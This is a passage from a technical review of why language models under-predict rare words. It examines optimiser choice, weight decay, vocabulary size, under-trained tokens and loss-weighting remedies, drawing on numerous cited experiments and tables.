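| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −2.72 | 7% | 0.228 |
| AdamW, β₂ = 0.95 | −2.25 | 11% | 0.183 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −0.06 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | −0.14 | 87% | 0.124 |
| SGD with momentum | −0.22 | 80% | 0.094 |

AMSGrad is a variant of Adam that divides by the largest value *v* has reached so far, so its step size does not rise again during a gap. AMSGrad's small ratio supports Kar's explanation, and so does the fact that the bias nearly disappears when β₂ rises to 0.999.

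It is less clear how much the bias harms the model overall. Adam with β₂ at 0.999 has almost no average bias on rare entries, yet its KL divergence is well above that of SGD, so something else must account for much of the gap. Kar does not separate out the contribution of rare entries. The larger uncertainty is whether any of this applies to real language models, since the language was synthetic, the model was tiny, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a large model trained on ordinary text.

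### Faster learning, lower end point

Kunstner and colleagues found that the loss on rare words falls faster with Adam, while Kar found that Adam can underestimate these words' probabilities. The two findings are compatible, because a model could learn a rare word much sooner with Adam and still end up giving it too little probability.

Both effects come from dividing each parameter's update by the size of its own gradients, which is easiest to see with sign descent. If every step uses the whole training set, a rare word's gradient has the right sign, and sign descent changes the word's score as fast as a common word's. If batches are small, most of them don't contain the rare word. Each batch without the word lowers its score by the step size η, however small its probability already is, and each batch that contains it raises the score by at most η. Kar proves that the score of any vocabulary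 entry found in fewer than half of the batches then falls on average at every step, without limit.

The GPT-2 experiment was also one in which Kar's bias should be negligible. Its batches had about 524,000 tokens, and Kunstner and colleagues used a standard implementation of Adam whose default β₂ is 0.999. With that value, even a word that occurred once in WikiText-103 would have a κ of only about 0.2.

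### Coupled Adam

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) introduces a version of Adam that treats rare and common words alike, to fix the shared drift of word vectors described in the previous section. Under SGD, the average of all the output vectors cannot move, because the pushes towards and away from each context cancel out.

Adam breaks this balance because it divides each entry's update by the square root of *v*, a running average of the entry's squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that *v* is roughly proportional to the entry's frequency. If one entry is 10,000 times rarer than another, its *v* is about 10,000 times smaller, so Adam multiplies its gradients by a factor about 100 times as large. Rare entries are mostly pushed away from the context, so enlarging their updates moves the average vector in that direction.

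Coupled Adam replaces each entry's *v* with the average over the whole vocabulary:

v̄ = (1 / V) × sum of vᵢ over all entries

All entries then share one step size, as in SGD, but that step size still adapts during training. The rest of the network uses ordinary Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared the two methods and also tried SGD, with a separately tuned learning rate, for the word vectors alone. The table gives the loss on new text for a GPT-2-type model with 125 million parameters.

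| Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | SGD for word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 3.14 | 3.12 | 3.17 |
| 10 billion | 3.07 | 3.03 | 3.07 |
| 20 billion | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

Even SGD overtook Adam with 20 billion tokens. This is surprising given Kunstner and colleagues' result, but here SGD trained only the word vectors, at 300 to 400 times the ordinary learning rate. A separate step size for each word therefore seems less important when Adam trains the rest of the network and training runs for long enough.

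Larger models needed more text before Coupled Adam matched Adam. With 1.3 billion parameters, Coupled Adam's loss was 2.448 after 26 billion tokens, compared with 2.433 for Adam. After 105 billion tokens, the losses were 2.277 and 2.278. A model with 2.6 billion parameters followed the same pattern. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained each of these larger models only once, so the final differences are too small to show that either method is better.

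Coupled Adam's slower start and better finish would make sense if it learns rare words more slowly than Adam but avoids Adam's bias. In Kar's small language model, Coupled Adam had a mean log ratio of −0.18 on rare entries, close to that of SGD. But Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not report the loss separately for rare and common words, so the improvement could have come from anywhere in the vocabulary.

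The vectors themselves clearly improved. With 125 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, the correlation between the similarity of two words' vectors and human ratings of their similarity rose from 0.05 with Adam to 0.57. With 1.3 billion parameters and 105 billion tokens, it rose from 0.52 to 0.67. One of the four sets of ratings consists of rare words, but the paper gives only the average over all four.

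### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once. Linear algebra can split the gradient of a matrix into separate patterns, each the product of an output direction *u* and an input direction *v*, with a strength *s*. (This *v* has nothing to do with Adam's running average.) Muon keeps the patterns and gives them all the same strength:

gradient = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

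Muon's step = −η × (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

In practice, it applies this to a running average of the gradients. Things the model sees often tend to produce stronger patterns in that average than things it rarely sees, so making the patterns equally strong should help the model learn rare things sooner.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared optimisers using invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often in the training text, and most appeared rarely. A model with 160 million parameters then answered questions about details such as birthdays and employers. Muon and Adam did equally well on the frequent people. Muon learned the rare people faster and more accurately than Adam, and SGD struggled with them.

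Most of Muon's advantage over Adam came from using it on the parts of the network thought to store facts, which are the feed-forward layers and the attention value and output matrices. On ordinary web text, a similar model had a loss of 3.92 after 10,000 steps with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for those parts gave 3.59. Using it only for the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position attends to the others, gave 3.89.

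The biographies tested rare facts rather than the prediction of rare words. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied rare words more directly in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. They trained small models on simple children's stories and measured top-1 and top-5 accuracy on new text, separately for frequent and rare tokens. Accuracy improved faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam in both groups, so Muon's advantage was not confined to rare tokens.

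Vasudeva and colleagues also analyse a simple linear model with classes of unequal size. Gradient descent learns the patterns of common classes first, while a simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same rate until each is complete. Both eventually reach the same solution, so Muon's advantage in this analysis is speed. In practice, its advantage over Adam is uncertain. Adam did better when they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they note that well-tuned versions of Adam remain competitive in large-scale training. In Lezane and colleagues' experiment, the loss on the rarest tokens rose and then fell with both Muon and AdamW.

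Muon normally trains only the network's hidden layers. Adam still trains the output layer and the input word vectors, so switching to Muon would not remove the bias that Kar describes.

### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step, in addition to the optimiser's own update. In AdamW, with λ as the strength of the decay:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − (Adam's step)

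Weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare and common words equally fast. Training on a word's occurrences pushes its vector towards the right contexts, which can make up for the shrinkage if the word is common, but a rare word's vector gets far fewer of these pushes.

Pinto and colleagues measured the effect by training four models, with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, on film reviews. They tested each value of λ with five random starting points. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, which for the smaller models was about 25 passes through the basic set of 25,000 reviews.

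| Weight decay λ | Average loss | Token-balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

The gap between the two losses described earlier widened with each increase in λ. Entries that occurred one to three times were harmed most, while those that occurred tens of thousands of times hardly changed.

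The effect is small at a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, where the token-balanced loss is 0.004 higher than without weight decay. Even at 1.0, the balanced loss is 0.163, which means the model typically gave the correct entry a probability of about 85%. The models had nearly memorised these reviews, so the figures may not apply to new text.

A λ of 0.1 may not be harmless in larger training runs, because the total shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Pinto and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 that fell gradually during training. A weight that received no other updates would have shrunk by about 22% over the run with λ at 1.0, and by about 2.5% with λ at 0.1. In a hypothetical but plausible longer run, with a learning rate of 0.0003 that falls to zero over 500,000 steps, a λ of 0.1 would shrink such a weight to less than a thousandth of its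 size. Large runs also provide far more examples of each word to counteract the shrinkage, so the results on film reviews don't show whether a λ of 0.1 would be harmless at that scale.

Pinto and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if training reached the best possible solution. They use a simplified model in which the numbers for each context can take any non-negative value and have a penalty of their own. There, the best solution ignores any entry that occurs *n* times or fewer, where

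n ≈ λ_W × λ_H × N²

Here *N* is the number of training positions, and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the output vectors and the context numbers. With a million positions and both penalties at 0.00001, the model would learn nothing about entries that occur 100 times or fewer. Halving both penalties would lower this cut-off to 25. The result requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries, and real language models use far fewer, so it supports the direction of the effect but cannot be used to predict which words a real model would ignore.

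Weight decay could raise the loss on rare words without lowering their average probability. Shrinking the output layer's weights brings all the scores closer together, which spreads probability more evenly across the vocabulary. A rare word would then lose probability in the few contexts where it belongs but gain some in the many others. In Kar's small model, adding weight decay to Adam slightly reduced the under-prediction of rare entries, moving the mean log ratio from −2.72 to −2.25. Pinto and colleagues measured the loss only where each entry occurred, so their results cannot show whether its average probability rose or fell.

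## Do larger models, more data or larger vocabularies close the gap?

More training text and larger models both help with rare words. A larger vocabulary lowers the average loss, but in the most detailed experiment on the subject it raised the loss on the rarest words. It is less certain that the gap between common and rare words closes, because larger models also get better at common words, and two sets of measurements conflict on which improve more.

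### Larger vocabularies on the same text

Developers have enlarged vocabularies because this usually lowers the average loss. To find out which words benefit, Kim trained the same model with four vocabularies, from 24,000 to 196,000 entries. The model had 85 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. Each version learned from the same 40 billion characters of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and Kim measured the loss on another 5 billion characters. Further runs used about three times as much text or a model with 450 million parameters.

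| Model and training text | Vocabulary entries | Loss, all words | Loss, 2,500 most common words | Loss, 20,000 rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.179 | 4.074 | 11.18 |
| Same | 196,000 | 3.136 | 3.977 | 13.40 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 24,000 | 2.991 | 3.845 | 10.20 |
| Same | 196,000 | 2.941 | 3.742 | 11.79 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 2.989 | 3.770 | 9.69 |
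| Same | 196,000 | 2.888 | 3.675 | 12.76 |

The loss on common words is higher than the overall loss because it is apparently averaged over word types, so "the" counts the same as the 2,500th most common word.

In the first pair of runs, the larger vocabulary lowered the overall loss by 0.043 but raised the loss on the rarest words by 2.2. Where a rare word occurred, the typical probability the model gave it fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000. The model therefore predicted rare words less well, but it did not necessarily under-predict them.

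The overall loss still falls because the 2,500 most common words make up 74% of the text and account for about three quarters of the loss. If the loss on every occurrence of these words fell by the 0.097 shown in the table, the overall loss would fall by about 0.07. The 20,000 rarest words would cancel that improvement only if they made up more than 3% of the text, and they evidently make up less.

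It may seem odd that common words gain at all. With 24,000 entries, over 95% of the 2,500 most common words already had an entry of their own, so the additional entries went to rarer strings. Kim's explanation is that the text as a whole becomes simpler. The measure of simplicity is roughly the size of the text after compression based on token frequencies alone:

size ≈ number of subword tokens × average of −log₂(token frequency)

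For 46 billion bytes of text, this fell from 10.74 billion bytes with the smallest vocabulary to 10.16 billion with the largest. A model that has to assemble fewer words from pieces can presumably learn more about how words follow one another.

#### Should developers exploit the imbalance?

Kim concludes that developers should exploit the imbalance between common and rare vocabulary entries rather than try to remove it. Average benchmark accuracy rose with vocabulary size, which fits the earlier point that common words also dominate the benchmarks.

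This is a good argument for anyone who wants a high score on those benchmarks, but the benchmarks can hardly detect damage to rare words. Kim also discusses an earlier finding that greater imbalance makes machine translation worse, and suggests that every mistranslated rare word lowers translation scores.

The overall gain from a larger vocabulary is also small. Doubling the learning rate lowered the loss of the 24,000-entry model from 3.179 to 3.141, nearly as much as an eightfold increase in vocabulary did. The larger vocabulary helped only when the model grew too. A 49,000-entry model with narrower layers, and a total size close to that of the 24,000-entry model, had a loss of 3.563.

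In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) compared 85 versions of one network, each trained with a different tokeniser (the program that splits text into vocabulary entries). On four benchmarks, they measured how each version's loss per byte correlated with its score. A strong negative correlation would mean that lower loss goes with better scores, but the correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a mathematics test. A slightly lower loss from a new vocabulary is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the model will be.

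They also point out that some vocabularies give a lower loss than others before training begins. An untrained model gives all *V* entries about the same probability, so its loss on a text is the number of tokens times ln *V*. On English web text, this loss per byte is lowest with about 24,000 entries.

The difference in starting loss does not explain either of Kim's results. Over the whole text, the model with the smallest vocabulary had the highest loss after training, despite starting with the lowest. On rare words, models with larger vocabularies usually start with a much lower loss. An untrained model with a 24,000-entry vocabulary has a loss of about 30 on a word split into three pieces, while one with 196,000 entries has a loss of about 12 on a word with its own entry. Yet the models with larger vocabularies ended with a higher loss on the rarest words.

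### Data and model size in the same experiment

With the vocabulary fixed at 24,000 entries, more text lowered the loss on the rarest words from 11.18 to 10.20, and the larger model lowered it to 9.69. These changes multiply the typical probability of a rare word by about 2.7 and 4.4. The loss on common words fell by only 0.23 and 0.30, so the gap narrowed in both cases. (The extra text may be more than three times as much, since the byte counts differ by a factor of over four.)

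With 196,000 entries, the order is reversed. More text lowered the rare-word loss by 1.6, while the larger model lowered it by only 0.6. The larger vocabulary therefore raised the rare-word loss by 2.2 in the original setting, 1.6 with more text and 3.1 in the larger model. This would make sense if rare entries in a large vocabulary have too few examples, because extra text supplies examples and extra parameters do not. However, three pairs of runs are limited evidence.

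More text also brings diminishing returns. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* covers more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a particular word in a particular sentence typically stays high at first, drops over a short stretch of training and then levels off. Many of these drops come early, and the number still to come falls roughly as a power law. In LeBrun and colleagues' artificial language, errors on rare sentences also shrank with more data and then levelled off.

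### One entry or several pieces?

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) found in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that a model gives a string of characters more probability when the string has its own vocabulary entry than when the tokeniser splits it. This seems at first to contradict Kim.

A simple comparison of strings with and without entries would be misleading, because the ones with entries are more common. Lesci and colleagues made use of the fact that byte-pair encoding adds entries one at a time, in a fixed order. A vocabulary of 32,000 stops at an arbitrary point in that order. The candidates just before and just after this point are about equally common, but only the earlier ones get an entry. The team took a window of 5,000 candidates around the cut-off and fitted:

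average log probability = a + b × rank + ψ × (1 if the string has its own entry, 0 if not)

ψ is the jump in average log probability at the vocabulary cut-off. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with a vocabulary entry had an average log probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those without. This difference of 2.88 makes strings with an entry about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, which makes them 2.7 times as probable. That was hardly smaller than in a model with 340 million parameters, and it did not shrink as training went on, so larger models may not remove it.

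A perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser split it. The jump therefore comes from a fault in the models, not from some strings being harder to predict. But the team measured probabilities only where the strings occurred, so the result does not show which strings get too little probability on average.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes. Lesci and colleagues estimate what happens to one string when it gains its own entry and the rest of the vocabulary stays the same. Kim added 172,000 entries at once, which also affects the words that remain split. Suppose a small vocabulary splits "flounce" into "fl" and "ounce", and a larger one gives "bounce", "pounce" and "trounce" their own entries. "Ounce" then appears less often in training, so the model has fewer chances to learn how to use it in "flounce".

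The number of examples may matter too. A model can learn about a split word from other words that contain the same pieces, but it learns about a word with its own entry only from that word's occurrences. This is a much greater disadvantage when the word occurs once than when it occurs thousands of times. In *LongTail-Swap*'s test of word meaning, larger vocabularies generally gave better results, except on words that occurred once in training. On those, a model with an entry for every whole word, trained on 100 million words, did no better than chance.

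Competition among more entries seems a less likely cause. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) describes a small model that predicts text byte by byte, so it needs 256 outputs. Adding outputs that were never correct, for a total of up to 4,096, left the loss at about 2.26. Unlike new entries in an ordinary vocabulary, these extra outputs took no training examples away from the real ones.

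Kim's figures do not separate rare words that gained an entry from those that stayed split, so they cannot settle which explanation matters more.

The effect on words that stay split may matter more. Lesci and colleagues found a similar jump at vocabulary cut-offs of 32,000 and 128,000 entries, so even much rarer strings benefit from having their own entry.

Giving a word its own vocabulary entry does not guarantee that a model handles it well. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. The models with larger vocabularies were no better at keeping the definitions of rare words.

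### Entries that training hardly touches

In extreme cases, a vocabulary entry never or almost never appears in the training text. This can happen because developers usually build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller body of text. When a model's input includes such an entry, the output can be garbled or unrelated. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), named after the notorious entry "SolidGoldMagikarp", introduced a way to find these entries automatically.

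Their method relies on the drift described earlier, in which training pushes the output vectors of unused entries in a similar direction. They average the vectors of entries known to be unused and rank the other entries by how closely their vectors point in the direction of that average. For models with separate input vectors, they look for unusually short input vectors instead. They then take the 2% of entries that look most under-trained and prompt the model to repeat each one. An entry counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

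Under-trained entries typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. A major cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B, which used the same collection for both, had 10 confirmed cases among about 50,000 entries. OLMo 7B uses the same tokeniser with different training text and had 178. Some under-trained entries are leftovers of byte-pair encoding, which keeps every intermediate piece. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because it was a step towards the user name "TheNitromeFan".

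The kind of entries developers add to a vocabulary therefore matters, as well as the number. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two vocabularies of similar size that share their first 90%. One fills the rest with more subwords and the other with sequences of several words. The one with multi-word sequences had far fewer entries that looked under-trained. Kim sees similar promise in SuperBPE, a tokeniser that also allows entries to span spaces. At 200,000 entries, it gave simpler text and less uneven token frequencies than ordinary byte-pair encoding.

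*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry in ten models, including recent ones, by asking each model to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 12% and 20% of entries. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, failed on 29,451 of 248,320. These figures are not counts of under-trained entries, because the test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's and a model that can repeat an entry may still fail to spell it or count its characters. Counting alone does not explain the high rates, since entries on which a model failed only that task made up between 15% and 29% of the failures. In two families, the larger model failed less often. The failure rate was 17.2% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 12.4% with 70 billion, and 18.4% for the smaller version of Gemma 4 and 13.8% for the larger.

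### Larger models and human readers

The best evidence that size helps with rare words comes from research on reading times, which tend to rise with a word's surprisal. Larger models predict text better, but their surprisal matches reading times less well. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) traced the poorer match to rare words.

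They used 25 autoregressive models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, with 70 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from four collections, which cover stories, newspaper editorials, a novel and short passages. The collections contain about 121,000 words in total and provided some 680,000 measurements for the analysis. They sorted the words into fifths by frequency in a large text collection. They then predicted reading times from word length, word frequency, each model's surprisal and a few other factors, and measured how far the predictions were from the real times.

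Surprisal differed most between small and large models for the rarest fifth of words. The fit to reading times also declined most steeply with model size for these words, in all four collections. Readers slow down at rare words, but a large model often predicts them fairly well, so its surprisal underestimates how long people take to read them.

Oh and colleagues examined eight Pythia models at nine points in training. For the first 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, model size made little difference to surprisal at any word frequency. From step 2,000, the larger models began to have lower surprisal, and by the end of training, after 300 billion tokens, their advantage was greater the rarer the word was.

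The team cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens to see what the larger models were doing differently. This raised the surprisal of rare words in every model, but it did so more in the larger ones, which had evidently been using distant context more. The larger models still did better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned more about which nearby words go together. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that larger Llama models rely less on overall word frequency.

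Memorisation could account for part of the advantage. The novel, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, is freely available online, and larger models may have memorised more of it. But the same pattern appears in the other three collections, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Larger models' probabilities can fit reading times worse without being wrong, since readers' expectations also differ from the true probabilities. Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a competing explanation for the poor fit in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They argue that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it, and that models move away from these statistics as they improve. This explanation is consistent with larger models predicting rare words better. *Surprisal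 from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch with brain scans.

### Does size help with the very rarest words?

Kim's measurements of published models suggest the opposite. Kim compared the 2,500 most common words in a web-based list of 333,333 words with the 10,000 least common.

| Model | Parameters | Loss, common words | Loss, rare words |
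|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion | 3.01 | 4.99 |
| Pythia | 7 billion | 2.55 | 4.93 |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 2.60 | 4.27 |
| OLMo-2 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 4.19 |

The larger models improved by 0.4 to 0.5 on common words and by less than 0.1 on rare ones, so the gap widened.

The two studies define "rare" very differently. The least common words in Kim's list occur about once per 100 million words, or 1 on the Zipf scale. Oh and colleagues used the rarest fifth of running text. In the earlier 50,000-word example, that fifth would begin at about rank 5,100 and include many everyday nouns. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters may help a lot with moderately rare words but very little with extremely rare ones.

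There is also reason to doubt the rare-word figures in the table. A loss of 4.99 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 150, which is surprisingly high for such rare words. The loss would make more sense as an average per word piece than as a total per word, but the paper's description of this test does not specify which it is. If it is an average per piece, the easily predicted endings of words would partly hide any improvement on the difficult first pieces.

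A more controlled experiment supports the view that size matters most for rare material. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes models trained on text that included special tasks at chosen frequencies. On frequent tasks, larger models needed fewer examples but otherwise progressed much like smaller ones. When a task appeared only about once in four million tokens, larger models reached a lower loss on it than smaller models with the same general loss, and the smaller models stopped improving one after another. The experiment used tasks rather than words, so its result applies to rare words only by analogy.

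### What is known about current models

None of the studies that sort results by word frequency covers a model with more than 72 billion parameters. White and Arase come closest to a frequency test of recent large models. They found that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 lost a little grammatical accuracy on rare words, with no steady trend by model size. Parashar and colleagues report that in worked answers to reasoning problems, the average confidence of LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, was 0.68 on the rarest band of tokens and 0.88 on the most common.

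Neither result shows whether rare words get too little probability, and none of these studies compares predicted with actual frequencies in each frequency band for a large current model. Anyone with enough computing power could make that comparison for an open-weight model. For closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, outsiders would need the probability of every word in a chosen text, which the developers do not generally provide. The public evidence on rare vocabulary in those two models is mainly users' reports of strange behaviour, which Tang and colleagues cite as signs that faulty vocabulary entries persist.

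## Which changes to training help rare words?

Giving more weight to errors on rare words during training makes a model assign those words more probability, but it does not necessarily teach the model which contexts they belong in. The largest measured gains come from weakening the training updates that lower rare words' scores, and from giving the model extra storage for every vocabulary entry. Kim would rather exploit the imbalance in word frequency than correct it, and Kar's remedies change the optimiser instead of the loss.

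### What weighting the loss does

Suppose training multiplies the loss on each word *i* by a weight wᵢ. In a context where the word's true probability is pᵢ and the model gives it qᵢ, the expected loss is:

weighted loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Moving a tiny amount of probability to word *i* lowers its part of the loss at a rate of wᵢpᵢ/qᵢ. At the minimum, no move from one word to another helps, so this rate must be the same for every word. Since the probabilities sum to one, the best predictions are:

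qᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

If a common word has a true probability of 0.9 and a rare one 0.1, and their weights are 1 and 5, the products are 0.9 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives predicted probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, so the rare word's predicted probability is more than three times its true one. With a weight above 9, the rare word would become the model's top prediction, and accuracy in this context would fall from 90% to 10%.

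Anyone who knows the weights can undo their effect on the predictions. Dividing each probability by its word's weight (0.64 by 1 and 0.36 by 5) and rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1 again. A developer could also apply the weights to an ordinary model's predictions without retraining it, so weighting during training is worthwhile only if it also makes the model learn more about rare words. It might, because a model of limited size makes errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. A fair test would undo the weights' effect and then compare the loss on rare words with an ordinary model's.

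The most obvious change is to weight each word by one over its frequency, which amounts to training on the token-balanced loss. This loss is a useful measure, but a poor training target for a model that has to predict ordinary text, because it makes the model overestimate rare words. Suppose "dog" occurs 100 times per million words, "cat" 60 times and "poodle" once, and their true probabilities in some context are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trained model would give "poodle" a probability of 0.90 and the other two about 0.05 each.

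These weights also make training erratic. In the earlier 50,000-word vocabulary, the rarest word would count 50,000 times as much as the most common one, so a single occurrence of it could dominate a batch. Gong, He and colleagues (2018) tried this weighting on translation models in *FRAGE*. BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by its overlap with human translations, fell from 27.30 to 26.04 for English to German and from 33.12 to 31.04 for German to English.

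### Weights that depend on the context

Focal loss, which comes from object detection in images, gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well:

focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × ln q

Here *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. When γ is 2, a word predicted at 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one predicted at 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. In the example with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the predictions that minimize this loss are about 0.69 and 0.31.

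Focal loss favours words that are unlikely in their context, however common they are overall. This usually helps rare words, but if a rare name is 90% likely in its context, focal loss lowers its probability.

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrow their weights from search engines. TF-IDF is high for a term that occurs often in one document but in few others. They calculate it for each token over a buffer of recent training passages:

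weight = (occurrences in this passage) × [ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1]

*N* is the number of passages in the buffer, and *n* is how many of them contain the token. The weights are then rescaled so that their average is one.

With 128 passages in the buffer, the part in square brackets is 1 for a token found in all of them and about 5.2 for a token found in only one. Li and colleagues intend this to reduce the weight of words like "the", but the other factor raises the weight of tokens that occur often in a passage. If "the" makes up 5% of a 256-token passage, it occurs about 13 times and gets a weight of about 13 before rescaling. A rare word that occurs once gets about 5.2. Taken literally, the formula gives a rare word more weight than "the" only if the rare word occurs at least three times in the passage.

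Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 1.1 billion to 13 billion parameters, mainly to stop them from memorising text. In the model where they adjusted every parameter, the longest stretch reproduced from a training passage fell from an average of 8.3 tokens to 3.5. Perplexity on new text improved in five of six comparisons, while exact-match accuracy on a question-answering test fell in all six, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The extra computation was under 3%. Li and colleagues did not break down the results by word frequency, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about rare words.

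MiLe loss gives more weight to positions where the model's prediction is uncertain. At each position, the weight is the same for every possible next word. As long as training treats it as a fixed number, it cancels out of the formula for qᵢ, so the best predictions are still the true probabilities. The weight changes how much each context counts in training, but it doesn't favour rare words over common ones.

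### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment, the classifier method that resembles removing *c* from GPT-2, has the same target as inverse-frequency weighting but reaches it by changing the scores. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, compute the training probabilities from each class's score zᵢ and frequency fᵢ:

training probability of i = exp(zᵢ + ln fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + ln fⱼ)

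These are ordinary probabilities, so at the optimum they match the true ones. Ranking the classes by zᵢ alone after training in effect divides each probability by the class's frequency. If the common word in the example is five times as frequent as the rare one, 0.9 and 0.1 again become 0.64 and 0.36. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities can keep ln fᵢ in the scores. Subtracting ln fᵢ from an ordinary model's scores after training is also meant to correct for frequency.

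Menon and colleagues prove that both methods belong to a family of losses with the same ideal solution, which minimises the error rate averaged equally over classes. The methods can still produce different models. If a model can fit its training data perfectly, weighting the examples changes little, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight. Logit adjustment still has an effect. If "dog" is 100 times as frequent as "poodle", the score of "poodle" has to be ln 100, or about 4.6, higher than the score of "dog" for the two to be treated as equal in training. This difference between the methods would matter most for small fine-tuning sets that a model nearly memorises.

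Menon and colleagues also give a reason to distrust a simpler correction, which divides each class's score by the length of its output vector. This correction assumes that common classes have longer vectors. They found that pattern in image classifiers trained using SGD with momentum, but with Adam the lengths were either unrelated to frequency or greater for rare classes. Most language models are trained with Adam, so the correction could easily make them worse at predicting rare words.

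Correcting for frequency twice lowers accuracy. The accuracies below come from *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), which compares corrections on a set of photographs in which the largest class has 100 times as many pictures as the smallest. Its balanced sampling draws pictures from every class equally often, which has the same effect as inverse-frequency weights.

| Correction | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
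|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

With both corrections, the ideal prediction is the true probability divided by the square of the frequency. Compared with logit adjustment alone, rare classes gain another 5 points, but common classes lose almost 14.

### Measuring a preference for common words

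*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* approaches the problem through sentence choice. Its frequency-bias score measures how much a model's grammatical judgements depend on which sentence has the more common words. The team calculated it from BLiMP, the set of minimal pairs that White and Arase later rewrote:

1. For each pair, find the tokens that differ and average the natural logarithms of their counts in the model's training text. For "Grace's piano teachers are known" the result is 8.35, and for "Grace's piano teachers are replied" it is 6.20.
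2. Subtract the wrong sentence's average from the right one's, which gives 2.15 here, and rank all the pairs by this difference.
3. Measure accuracy separately on the top third, where the right sentence has the more common words, and on the bottom third, where the wrong one usually does.
4. Subtract the bottom third's accuracy from the top third's.

The calculation leaves out the middle third, where the frequencies are similar. It also leaves out the 15% of BLiMP pairs that differ only in word order or in an added word.

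The team trained standard versions of OPT, RoBERTa and T5 on the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus and found scores as high as 13.7 points. A smaller version of RoBERTa, the base model for the other experiments, scored 9.8. These models therefore made considerably more mistakes when the wrong sentence had the more common words.

The score is informative only alongside overall accuracy, because a model that guesses at random would score zero without having learned any grammar.

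### Sharing credit among similar words

Ordinary label smoothing reduces the score considerably by itself. If it spreads a share α of the training target evenly over *V* entries, the best prediction for a word with true probability *p* is roughly:

q = (1 − α)p + α/V

The team's vocabulary has 8,192 entries. With α at 0.5, no entry's ideal probability falls below about 0.00006. Suppose that in some gap a common verb has a true probability of one in 1,000 and a rare verb has one of one in a million. The model should then give them probabilities of about 0.00056 and 0.00006. The common verb's advantage shrinks from 1,000-fold to about 9-fold, even if the model has learned nothing new about either verb.

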